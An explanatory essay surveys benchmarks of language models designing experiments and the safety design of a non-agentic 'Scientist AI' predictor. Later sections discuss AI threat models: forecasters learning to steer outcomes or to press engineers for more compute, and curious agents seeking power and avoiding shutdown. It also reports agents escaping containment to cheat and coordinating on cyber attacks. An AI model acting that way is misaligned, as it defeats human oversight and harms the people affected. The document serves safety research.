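The experimenting was fairly easy to copy because the expert always worked through all the variables in order. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the network learned to test only those, even in combinations it had never seen. This still falls short of working out which experiment would be most informative. The variety of the recordings also mattered, as the network did poorly on new graphs when trained on 195 graphs instead of 1,277.

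In another task, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the network got a reward for picking the odd one out in whichever feature counted. It could change the objects' features to find out which one that was. It learned much better when it also had to predict short explanations during training, such as one saying that shape counted.

Explanations helped even when the data were completely confounded. When the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture, the rewards gave no evidence of which feature mattered. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those given explanations about texture chose by texture. A mistaken explanation would presumably have taught them the wrong rule just as effectively.

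Finally, the researchers tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word of a text. In its prompt, they put four example games in which only two of the three features ever counted, and then had it play a game in which the third did. Chinchilla could work out by experiment that the third feature counted, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

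### Know-how and new facts

Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, measured separately what a model gains from know-how and from fresh trials. In their simulated physics puzzles, the player places a red ball so that, for example, it drops onto a catapult and flings a green ball into a basket. Claude Sonnet 4.6 practised on some layouts, and a language model turned the results into notes on what works. The researchers then froze the notes and tested Claude on new layouts of the two hardest puzzles:

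| What Claude had | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Neither notes nor trials | 0% |
| Trials but no notes | about 16% |
| Notes but no trials | 19% |
| Notes and longer reasoning, but no trials | 45% |
| Notes, and trials that show only success or failure | 90% |
| Notes, and trials with full details | 91% |

In one catapult puzzle, the target was at position 3.50. Following the notes, Claude started with a low drop, and the green ball landed too far, at 4.78. With a higher drop it landed at −0.92, behind the catapult. Claude then tried the midpoint, as the notes recommend after a jump like that, and the ball landed at 3.29, close enough to the target. Claude used a method from earlier practice but got the numbers for this catapult by running the trials.

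A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 6% and 0% of the two puzzles without the notes, and 100% and 76% with notes and trials. The trials partly replace calculation, since anyone who knew the simulator's exact rules could work out where the ball would land. A better reasoner might therefore solve more than 45% without trials.

### People who explore and people who watch

People also seem to learn more from experiments they choose themselves. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 306 adults a machine and four objects, some of which, called "nexioms", could switch it on. The machine needed either one nexiom on it (the "any" rule) or all of them at once (the "all" rule). Participants had to identify the nexioms and the rule.

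A third of the participants explored freely. Another third each watched the tests and outcomes of a matched explorer. The rest proposed tests of their own, but saw the outcomes of a matched explorer's tests instead. The "all" rule separated the groups most clearly:

| Group | Identified the right objects | Identified the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 69% | 82% |
| Watchers | 45% | 69% |
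| Proposers | 12% | 57% |

The watchers saw exactly what the explorers saw, so a perfect reasoner would have done equally well in either group. The explorers' advantage must come from how people think, perhaps because explorers can test whatever they are unsure about at that moment. Their advantage doesn't show that an AI would also learn less from other people's experiments than from its own.

The proposers did little better than guessing, which would score 6% on the objects and 50% on the rule. Anyone who attributed an outcome to the test they had just proposed would have drawn the wrong conclusion. An AI system that proposes experiments would have the same problem if people ran a different experiment without telling it.

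Six language models explored the same kind of machine. The table shows how often they and the human explorers got both the objects and the rule right.

| | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Human explorers | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
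| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The "all" rule is harder because a successful test of two objects together doesn't show whether one of them would have been enough. GPT-5 did better than the average person. Samiei and colleagues emphasize that the models fall short of the top human explorers, whom they define as people who got everything right. None of the models observed a matched explorer's tests, so we can't tell how much they gained from choosing their own.

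### Past records plus a budget of interventions

Four objects allow only 15 different tests. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses systems that are harder to search. A model gets two past records of a crystal's resonance frequency and properties such as temperature and radiation. It can then change one property at a time on a test crystal and see what happens to the rest. Finally, it must calculate the frequency of a second crystal that follows the same hidden equations.

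The models also had to write down the causal graph. The graph score below combines the share of a model's arrows that are right with the share of true arrows it found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Variables | Interventions allowed | GPT-5.2, right frequency | GPT-5.2, graph score | GPT-5-mini, right frequency | GPT-5-mini, graph score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 100% | 1.00 | 90% | 0.89 |
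| 4 | 12 | 94% | 0.96 | 48% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 16 | 92% | 0.91 | 18% | 0.70 |
| 6 | 20 | 80% | 0.84 | 24% | 0.63 |
| 7 | 24 | 64% | 0.75 | 16% | 0.52 |

Allowing more than three interventions helped little. In a separate set of runs on four-variable systems, GPT-5-mini had a graph score of 0.60 when given three records and no interventions. Three interventions raised the score to 0.72, but 24 raised it only to 0.73. GPT-5.2 went from 0.65 to 0.96 with three interventions and stayed there with twelve, but it had little left to learn by then, whereas GPT-5-mini stopped improving much while it still had plenty to learn.

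Interventions weren't necessary for predicting the frequency. GPT-5.2 got 92% of the six-variable systems right from 20 records alone, compared with 80% from two records and up to 20 interventions. The frequency in these systems is an exact weighted sum of other properties, so a model with enough records can find the weights by solving simultaneous equations. But GPT-5.2's graph score from records alone was only 0.47, mostly because it left out arrows between the other properties.

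The graph score probably also reflects how fully a model reports what it has inferred. With interventions but no past records, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in at least 98% of four-variable systems, but its graph scores were between 0.22 and 0.32. It could hardly have predicted so accurately without inferring more about the system than it reported.

Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini the results of a well-chosen series of interventions instead of letting it choose its own. Its accuracy on the frequency, which was the question it had to answer, rose from 48% to 90% with four variables and from 24% to 44% with six. Its graph scores fell by about 0.06, and the researchers conclude that supplied experiments can't replace a model's own choices. But the gains in accuracy are encouraging for models trained on records, as long as those records include good experiments.

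GPT-5-mini also tended to stop too early. It left about half of its intervention budget unused in both successful and failed runs, and the failed runs often ended with a hypothesis that contradicted data it had already collected. When it had to check its hypothesis against the data before answering, its accuracy with four variables rose from 48% to 60%.

### Misreading good evidence

In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the evidence is misleading in ways a good experimenter should notice. A model designs drones by deciding how strongly to protect each of seven parts. It can test 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design, but it sees damage only on the drones that return.

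In one family of scenarios, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone. Drones with broken antennas therefore survive more often, so many of the drones that return have broken antennas. If the antenna is strengthened, more drones are lost, even though strengthening it looks like the obvious remedy.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 30 models, achieved an average survival rate of 68%. Picking a design at random gives 52%, and the best possible designs achieve 78–85%, depending on the scenario. The comparison with the best designs is a little unfair, because they were found using full knowledge of the hidden system. The survival rate in a batch of 20 drones can easily be ten percentage points off by chance, so even an ideal experimenter would sometimes miss the best design.

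But the models also made avoidable mistakes. In 74% of 504 antenna sessions, they tried at most two levels of protection for at least one of the parts. In about 10%, they found that a weakly protected antenna worked well and then submitted a design with a strongly protected one. In one session, Claude reached 70% survival with the antenna's protection at 5, then submitted a design with it at 10. Only 5–7% of all sessions earned any credit for explaining the causes.

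Being able to experiment didn't reliably help. According to the CausalGame website, five models averaged 60.5% survival when they could test designs in a standard loop, and 61.3% when they had only the existing data and one attempt. With a more capable coding framework, they reached 67.4%. These setups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experimenting.

### Never running the right experiment

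Newer models have other difficulties. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a production system, such as a greenhouse or a bioreactor, whose output has dropped. The model has 15 experiments, each on 400 units, to find out which of about 25 controls will restore it. The researchers assigned the controls' effects at random, so the model can't rely on what it has read about such systems.

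GPT-6 Astra both fixed the system and explained the cause in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. The next table shows how often the three leading models found a working fix, with or without a correct explanation.

| What makes the problem hard | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one control reaches the hidden cause | 65% | 61% | 83% |
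| Only a medium dose works | 37% | 61% | 72% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 50% | 61% |
| There are two independent causes | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 0% | 6% |

Models that tried a working fix almost always recommended it, so most failures came from models that never tried one. Most open-weight models tested a control that mattered on its own in fewer than half the cases. The strongest models usually found the right controls but often missed the dose or combination that worked.

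A model can be good at answering causal questions and still be poor at deciding what to ask. On simple questions that already named the comparison to make, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96% right, while GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, got only 62% in the same set-up.

### What permission to experiment is worth

In theory, active learning can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, for example from 999 to ten in the search for a toxic dose, but only if the learner chooses good tests and interprets them correctly. A learner that picks doses at random gains almost nothing from being allowed to choose.

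Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, measured this difference directly. They compared two language models with PC, a classical algorithm that infers causal graphs from independence tests, on systems with four to seven variables. When PC could intervene, it followed a simple rule: pick the variable with the most arrows whose direction is still unknown. The scores, where 100% is perfect, show how well each method recovered the arrows and their directions:

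| Method | Without interventions | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Random graph | 23.6% | – |

Interventions tripled the algorithm's score but didn't improve the language models' scores. Claude did slightly worse with them, though this could be chance. In some cases, it seems to have inferred the right directions from the records, then changed them after misreading the results of its interventions. These models had to read tables of raw numbers without running code, and newer models might do better.

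Developers train the recent models in these tests by trial and error with rewards, as well as on records. The models' scores show that choosing experiments remains difficult even with this extra training, but they don't show how well a model trained only on records would experiment. Chinchilla, which had no reward training, is a better example of such a model, but its task was far simpler.

Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, investigated which step is difficult. They gave ten models five simulated experiments each to work out which of 20 mechanisms explained a chemical reaction. After each experiment, software calculated how well every mechanism fitted the results. All the models were good at recognizing which mechanisms were still plausible, but they differed widely in how well they designed experiments to distinguish between those mechanisms.

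In two runs on the same reaction, for example, the models narrowed the possibilities to the same few mechanisms. One then proposed starving the reaction of its starting material, which should stall it under one mechanism but not under two of the others. The other proposed adding some of the product, which had little to do with the difference it was trying to test. Telling the models to reason through each step improved their written predictions but didn't clearly change how often they found the right mechanism.

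The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, beat a fixed plan that spread the experiments evenly, but a program that simulated the mechanisms and estimated each experiment's expected information gain beat both. A language model could use such a program instead of its own judgement, at least when someone can list the possible mechanisms in advance.

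## Why would designers forbid a predictor to intervene?

An AI system that fed the additive to ten volunteers would probably soon know whether it causes the illness. The designers of the Scientist AI still don't want it to run such experiments itself, because an experimenter needs most of the properties they think make AI systems dangerous.

### Three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars", building on ideas from David Krueger and Max Tegmark. Affordances are the ways a system can act on the world, so a model that can send emails has more of them than one that can only print a number. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, as when a chess program chooses moves that make winning more likely. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

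The designers of the Scientist AI argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world) to escape human control, so removing any one of them should prevent most loss-of-control disasters. The Scientist AI should keep its intelligence but have no goals. Its only affordance is to output a probability, and it has little choice about which one, because each question has one correct answer given the data and the prior. Restricting both goals and affordances gives the designers a backup if one restriction fails.

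Small details of training can give a predictor a goal. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no goal in this sense, but it acquires a preference if its trainers artificially give one class twice as much weight as another.

A system that runs its own experiments needs all three pillars. It has to set variables in the world, prefer informative results to uninformative ones, and have enough knowledge to choose between experiments. It also has to store earlier results, whereas the Predictor starts afresh with every question so that it can't keep track of a goal. The robot that studied yeast genes had these properties too, but its knowledge was limited to some yeast chemistry and it could only mix nutrients. Bengio and colleagues accept that narrow agents such as drug-discovery robots may be safe, but are much more worried about agents that match or exceed human intelligence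 in most subjects.

### When accuracy rewards meddling

Even a system that only makes forecasts can learn to influence events if its developers train it on what happens afterwards. Suppose a system forecasts how likely each of 100 struggling restaurants is to close within a year, and the banks read its forecasts. If it gives each restaurant a 50% chance, the banks keep lending and 50 close. If it gives each a 95% chance, the banks call in their loans and 95 close.

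A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the restaurant closes and 0 if it doesn't. The 50% forecasts have an average squared error of 0.25, and the 95% forecasts have an average of 0.0475. Developers who kept the more accurate version would therefore keep the one that closed 45 extra restaurants, even though nobody had asked it to.

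Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* warns against optimizing for errors after deployment, because a very capable system might reduce its future errors by influencing engineers to give it more computing power. Bengio also wants to rule out anticipated effects, because a system could model how biased answers would change the world and learn from that model without any real contact with it.

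*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) calls an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve a learner's performance, "revealed" if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the learner actually does it. In the restaurant example, the incentive to forecast 95% is present whatever the developers do. They can hide it by training only on old records, because then no version gets credit for closures that its own forecasts caused.

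Developers can't easily tell from a system's behavior whether an incentive is hidden from it. A small or briefly trained model may fail to pursue an incentive that a larger or longer-trained one would. Krueger and colleagues therefore test learners in extremely simple environments, where they can be confident that a learner will pursue any incentive revealed to it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* requires this kind of hiding, under the name consequence-invariant training. Developers must never use the real-world effects of a model's outputs to change or select the model. They fix the dataset before training starts, and they can't choose between saved versions of the model based on how well each one's forecasts did after release. If they later learn which restaurants closed, they may add this as an ordinary record to the dataset for a new training run. The Predictor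 can still learn what would happen if banks read a 95% forecast, but training never rewards it for causing that outcome.

This would be hard to maintain over many years. A company that retrained its system every few months and kept the designs that worked best for customers would again be selecting its models by real outcomes, only more slowly.

Most current agents learn from outcomes. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyber attacks. He hypothesises that training by trial and error, together with the imitation of human writing, causes such behaviour.

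### Is curiosity any safer?

Perhaps developers could reward a system only for learning. Laurent Orseau proposed such "knowledge-seeking agents" in 2011. *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper on a software demonstration of several theoretical agents, explains that a knowledge-seeking agent's utility is the knowledge it gains about its environment, so it doesn't need an external reward.

But harmful experiments can be very informative. An agent that valued only information would feed some people the additive and give others the illness, because it would need both experiments to tell the city's three models apart. Its designers could add a penalty for harm, but the agent would then have to predict an experiment's harm before running it, and often running it is the only way to find out.

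*MISR* (2024), a set of tests for AI agents, points out that seeking knowledge can also lead to seeking power. Bengio and his co-authors count knowledge of one's environment among the "instrumental goals", which help with almost any other goal. An agent that wants to learn more can use better instruments and more computing power, and it has a reason to avoid being switched off during an experiment.

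In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that thorough exploration is dangerous for the explorer too. They studied agents that are certain to end up acting optimally in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying every option forever, because a lever that has done nothing a million times might start producing rewards tomorrow.

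It follows that any event either happens at some point or eventually becomes permanently impossible for the agent to cause. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then with probability 1 the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and his co-authors call an agent in the second state "incapacitated", since a capable agent in the real world could normally destroy itself. The proof assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal rewards forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring.

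The theorem applies to an agent that runs forever and must meet a very demanding guarantee, and a real system can avoid the conclusion by leaving some things untried. The theorem's practical lesson is that much of the theory of trial-and-error learning assumes an agent can recover from every mistake, which is reasonable for a video game but not for a laboratory that handles viruses.

Cohen and his co-authors propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and no longer needs the mentor's help. But it isn't guaranteed to do better than the mentor, and if the mentor never tries a promising option, Mentee may never learn about it.

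### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

Consequence-invariant training removes one reason for a Predictor to become dangerous, but training could still produce a dangerous one by accident. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* puts a limit on the probability of this:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The designers first specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. The paper measures changes in the event's probability p in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, 2.2 for 90% and −2.2 for 10%. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers through a guardrail would raise the event's log-odds by more than a set amount, compared with releasing no answers.

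Next, imagine sorting all the Predictors that training might start from into bands. Those in the same band have about the same loss, which measures how far their answers are from the correct posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If at most one in a billion Predictors in each band is dangerous at the start, and training multiplies this by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. (These figures are invented. Nobody knows the real ones.)

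The proof takes only a few lines. The overall chance of a dangerous Predictor is a weighted average of the shares in the bands, and none of those shares can exceed C_bad × R_shell. The difficult part is showing that the two factors are small, and here the paper offers arguments and no proof:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if training can raise the dangerous share in a band only by a limited factor |
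| The exact posterior is itself consequence-invariant | Proved |
| R_shell is small | Argued |
| C_bad is small | Argued |
| The exact posterior, used behind its guardrail, is safe enough | Assumed |

The argument about R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a Predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to let through 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If each of these errors occurs in one Predictor in 100, and the errors are independent, the fraction of Predictors that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

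The paper offers this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence matters a lot to the figure, though, because a single false belief can cause thousands of errors. A Predictor that wrongly rated one kind of advice harmless would pass it in every conversation, and the share of such Predictors might be closer to one in 100. The paper acknowledges that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the errors that cause harm barely affect the loss.

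C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards the dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if a property that lowers the loss correlates with being dangerous. Researchers can't calculate either factor in practice. They could refute the argument about R_shell by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but a failure to find any wouldn't confirm it.

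The paper also gives a simpler argument for readers who doubt the claim about C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, so it ends up as safe as the posterior. This argument doesn't rule out danger earlier in training, and it relies on the assumption in the last row of the table.

The argument for a small C_bad also explains why the designers don't want the Predictor to learn from its own experiments. Training it on feedback from its own interactions with the world "leaves the setting analyzed here", in the paper's words. Training could then favour dangerous Predictors because of what they do, and not only by accident.

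### Forecasts are interventions too

Anyone who reads a forecast may act on it, so a Predictor with users affects the world even if it never runs an experiment. When publishing a forecast changes the outcome, as it does when banks react to the restaurant forecasts, this is called performative prediction. Both 50% and 95% would turn out to be correct if published, so the system can't choose between them on accuracy alone, even though the choice determines what happens to 45 restaurants.

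In 2025 Bengio and his co-authors suggested asking a predictor what would happen if its answer had no influence on the world. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this describes the wrong world, because somebody does read the answer. Suppose 40 of 100 restaurants would close if there were no forecast. The system reports 40%, some banks get nervous, and 45 close.

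*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* treats the published forecast as an intervened variable. The Predictor works out the probability of closure under do(forecast = q) for different values of q. Ordinary code around the Predictor, which the paper calls the scaffold, then looks for a forecast that would still be right after people had read it:

q = P(closure | do(forecast = q))

If several values pass, the scaffold chooses one by an explicit rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the value with the least predicted harm. Under that rule, it would publish 50%. If no value passes, it can use the one that comes closest to passing. The outcome never feeds back into the current training run, so training can't teach the Predictor to prefer one of these futures.

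The paper's formal definition of consequence-invariance requires a symmetry. If two possible futures are interchangeable under the prior, swapping them must not affect how a Predictor is trained. In a simple example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling. A Predictor could steer the marker to a spot ten steps to the right by forecasting "right" whenever the marker is to the left of that spot and "left" whenever it is to the right. The mirror image of this strategy steers the marker to a spot ten steps to the left.

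A fully consequence-invariant Predictor must give mirror-image forecasts at mirror-image positions, so it can't steer the marker towards one spot over the other. It could still hold the marker at its starting point, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry prevents only some kinds of steering. How much protection it offers outside toy examples depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper doesn't analyse.

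Heitzig is also uneasy about letting the system choose between self-fulfilling answers, since a capable system might learn to exploit whatever rule it uses. He would have it report a range calculated by a fixed procedure. In simple cases, the range runs from what would happen with no forecast to the value that repeated forecasting settles on. If publishing 40% leads to 45% closing, publishing 45% leads to a little more, and this levels off at 50%, the answer is "40% to 50%". A variant that includes every self-fulfilling value would remove the choice, but its range would extend at least to 95% and give the banks very little information.

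Treating the forecast as an intervention requires knowing how people will react to it, which is a causal question. Old forecasts are a poor guide because analysts mostly predicted closure for restaurants that were already failing. The designers suggest deliberately creating small situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the dataset. So even the plan for a Predictor that doesn't experiment includes experiments on the effects of its answers.

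### Safe according to whom?

When LawZero released the safety case, it said there was "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This is plausible if accuracy means closeness to the posterior, since a Predictor that matches the posterior has no hidden agenda. But the posterior can be wrong about the world. The theorem measures a Predictor's danger using the posterior's probabilities, and it excludes harm from mistakes caused by missing data. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't settle whether the data are good enough to recognize the relevant hazards.

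This gap matters for a guardrail because checking an action always requires answering a causal question, and more records of the same kind may never be enough to answer it.

The additive can illustrate the problem, though the case is invented and the calculation doesn't test any real guardrail. Suppose an AI agent that manages the city's food supply proposes putting the additive in everybody's food. The guardrail has only the survey, and gives equal probability to the harm, craving and gene models. The paper's rule compares releasing an answer with withholding it. For an action, we can compare the action to a safe default, which here is a city without the additive.

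| | Ill, if everyone eats it | Ill, if nobody eats it | Excess log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm model | 90% | 10% | 4.39 |
| Craving model | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Gene model | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Guardrail's estimate | 63.3% | 36.7% | 1.09 |

The guardrail averages the probabilities and gets an excess of ln(0.633 / 0.367) − ln(0.367 / 0.633), which is 1.09. The true excess is either 4.39 or 0. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail blocks the additive, which is a mistake if the craving or gene model is true. With a threshold of 2, it allows the additive, and if the harm model is true, 90% of the city falls ill instead of 10%.

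No threshold gives the right decision in all three cases, because the guardrail makes the same estimate from the same survey in each. If the designers had set the acceptable excess at 2, the additive wouldn't make the Predictor behind this guardrail count as dangerous under the theorem, even if the harm model were true, because the posterior estimate of the excess is only 1.09.

Averaging still has an advantage over ordinary training. Bengio and colleagues point out that when several explanations fit equally well, a conventional neural network can assign all probability to one of them. Such a network might report an excess of 0 with complete confidence, whereas the average at least shows a reason for concern.

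Equal priors are also a convenient assumption. The Scientist AI's prior would favour simple theories, halving a theory's probability for each extra bit in its description. Suppose dates have ruled out the craving model, and the gene model takes ten more bits to describe than the harm model because it includes a hidden gene. The harm model then starts out 1,024 times as probable. The guardrail's estimate becomes 4.39 to two decimal places, the same as if the harm model were certain. If the gene model is true, no number of surveys will correct that estimate.

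A real system should do better than that because it would have read about many trials in which a promising correlation turned out to be confounded. It could learn from them to take hidden causes seriously, even if they make a theory longer. Its caution about untested actions would then come partly from experiments people had already run on other questions.

### What caution costs

The designers' main reply is that a guardrail should block an action when it is unsure. Bengio says in his talk that if the AI doesn't know whether an action is harmful, "we should be conservative and not do the action." The 2026 safety case likewise favors abstaining when the stakes and the uncertainty are both high.

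Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out a systematic way to be cautious. They consider several theories that fit the data equally well. One is true, but nobody knows which. Most of the theories could easily be wrong about the risk of an action, but because the true one is among them, the highest estimate of the risk is never too low. In the additive example, the harm model gives the highest estimate, so the guardrail blocks the additive whether or not it is harmful.

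A committee with a member for every theory that fits the data would block almost everything. Suppose half of the city's people whistle, half have colds, and the records show no correlation between the two. A missing correlation doesn't rule out an effect, so 75% might still have colds if everyone whistled and only 25% if nobody did. That is an excess of 2.2, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block whistling.

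The guardrail therefore has to give less weight to implausible theories. One rule in the 2024 paper multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm as its estimate. The paper proves that this estimate is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm if the data are independent samples, the true theory is among those considered, and no two theories predict the same distribution of data. Under these conditions, the true theory ends up with nearly all of the posterior probability.

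The three models of the additive violate the last condition, since they make identical predictions about the survey. With equal probabilities, the rule happens to choose the harm model, whose product is 0.30, against 0.17 for each of the others. But if the harm model has a probability of 10% and the others have 45% each, its product is 0.09 and theirs are 0.225. The rule then picks a model in which the additive does nothing and the risk of illness is 50%, when the actual risk may be 90%.

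Abstaining can be dangerous too. If a patient is dying, blocking an untested drug isn't obviously the careful choice. The 2026 safety case assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative option, and says that situations where it isn't need a separate analysis. It also warns that many actions, each just under the threshold, could add up to a large risk.

Data from an intervention would help far more than a better threshold. If ten volunteers ate the additive and five fell ill, the probability of the harm model would drop from a third to 0.3%, and the guardrail's estimate would drop from 1.09 to 0.01. If nine fell ill, the estimate would rise to 4.0. A threshold of 1 would then give the right answer in either case. But the trial would require feeding people the additive, and the guardrail's estimate for each volunteer beforehand is the same 1.09 that made it block the additive for the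 city. Somebody would have to decide that the risk to ten people is acceptable because the result could protect everyone else.

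## Can people run the experiments for it?

Bengio and colleagues, who proposed the Scientist AI in 2025, do want people to run trials like the one with ten volunteers. In the research cycle they describe, the system suggests experiments and people carry them out. The system could then learn from interventions chosen to settle open questions, though only as fast as people can run them. But its suggestions would also influence the data that later versions learn from, which is close to the kind of feedback its designers want to rule out.

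### How the system would pick experiments

The system starts with existing data and works out a posterior over the theories that could explain them. It then looks for experiments whose outcomes the likely theories predict differently. People run some of these experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle repeats.

There are far too many possible experiments to score every one, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network, the experiment generator, to produce good ones directly. They would use GFlowNets (generative flow networks), a method that trains a network to produce higher-scoring candidates more often, rather than always producing the top-scoring one. An experiment's score is its expected information gain.

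Working out that gain for even one experiment means averaging over every theory and every outcome. A separate network would learn to estimate it from synthetic examples, and making each example takes three steps:

1. Sample an experiment from an exploratory version of the generator.
2. Sample a relevant theory from the posterior.
3. Sample an outcome that the experiment might have if that theory were true.

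The Predictor then supplies two probabilities for that outcome: one assuming the sampled theory, and one averaged over all the theories. The logarithm of their ratio is the number that the estimator has to learn to predict. For feeding the additive to one volunteer, with the harm, craving and gene models equally likely, the examples look like this:

| Sampled theory | Sampled outcome | Share of examples | Number to predict (bits) |
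|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Ill | 30% | 0.51 |
| Harm | Well | 3.3% | −1.87 |
| Craving or gene | Ill | 33.3% | −0.34 |
| Craving or gene | Well | 33.3% | 0.45 |

The individual numbers vary a lot, and some are negative, but they average 0.125 bits, exactly the expected information gain of this experiment. A network trained on enough examples learns such averages. It can then score a new experiment in one step, and the generator can train on those scores.

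The score doesn't measure harm, so giving one person the illness to see whether they start eating the additive also scores 0.125 bits. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the Scientist AI to also act as a guardrail on the generator.

A generator that proposes varied experiments is useful here because it may find a harmless substitute for a harmful one. If doctors have a cure for the illness, researchers could cure some patients and watch what they eat. In the craving model, only about 10% of the cured patients would still eat the additive, compared with 90% in the other two models. Curing one patient would provide 0.48 bits of information, nearly four times as much as making somebody ill, and an ethics committee would be much more likely to approve it.

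The procedure depends on which theories the system has found. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter, with no guarantee of ever having found them all. They plan to supply every theory that scientists have proposed, which might have prevented the robot Adam's mistake about glutaminase. This wouldn't help with a theory that nobody has proposed yet, since none of the simulated outcomes would come from it.

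### How much a few rounds recover

If people run the suggested experiments in batches, the system can choose each batch using the results of the previous one. Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*, worked out how many batches, or rounds, are needed to get most of the benefit. Their example is an institute where technicians carry out experiments that scientists suggest. The technicians can run several at once, but every round of discussion between the two groups takes time.

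Their simplest example is a chain of 100 variables. One of them, the source, affects its neighbours, which affect the next variables along, and so on to both ends. Observation reveals the order of the variables but not which one is the source. If researchers intervene on a variable and only its right-hand neighbour responds, the source must be further left. Choosing one intervention at a time, they can halve the remaining stretch at each step and need at most six. If they have to plan every intervention in advance, they need 50, one on every second variable.

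With two rounds, they can begin by intervening on every tenth variable. If the source is number 42, the results place it between 40 and 50. They can then find it with four more interventions, on numbers 42, 44, 46 and 48. That makes 14 in total, so looking at the results once partway through saves 36 of the 50 interventions.

For causal graphs in general, Choo and Shiragur compare the number of interventions with the minimum needed to verify the graph, meaning to confirm it if somebody has already guessed it correctly. (For the chain, that takes one.) With n variables and r rounds, their method needs more than this minimum by a factor of the order of

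min(r, log2 n) × n^(1/min(r, log2 n))

They also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from constant factors. For 1,024 variables, the formula gives:

| Rounds | Factor, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 |

Most of the saving comes from the second round. For a chain of 1,024 variables, a single round takes 512 interventions because researchers have to cover every place where the source might be. With two rounds, about 32 interventions cut the chain into short pieces, and about 32 more search the one piece that still matters. With five rounds, each round needs only about four. After that, each extra round adds about as many interventions as it saves. These estimates for two and five rounds leave out constant factors. If researchers choose interventions one by one, they need at most ten.

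Choo and Shiragur make the usual assumptions of unlimited samples and no hidden common causes. The figures in the table also depend on each intervention changing only one variable. If researchers can randomise any number of variables at once, the scheme of Eberhardt and colleagues needs only 11 experiments for 1,024 variables, and people can plan all of them in advance. Pauses between rounds are therefore most valuable in fields where experimenters can change only a few variables at a time.

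They can also be valuable when an experiment needs many correct choices in a row, as in the 20-stage chemical synthesis.

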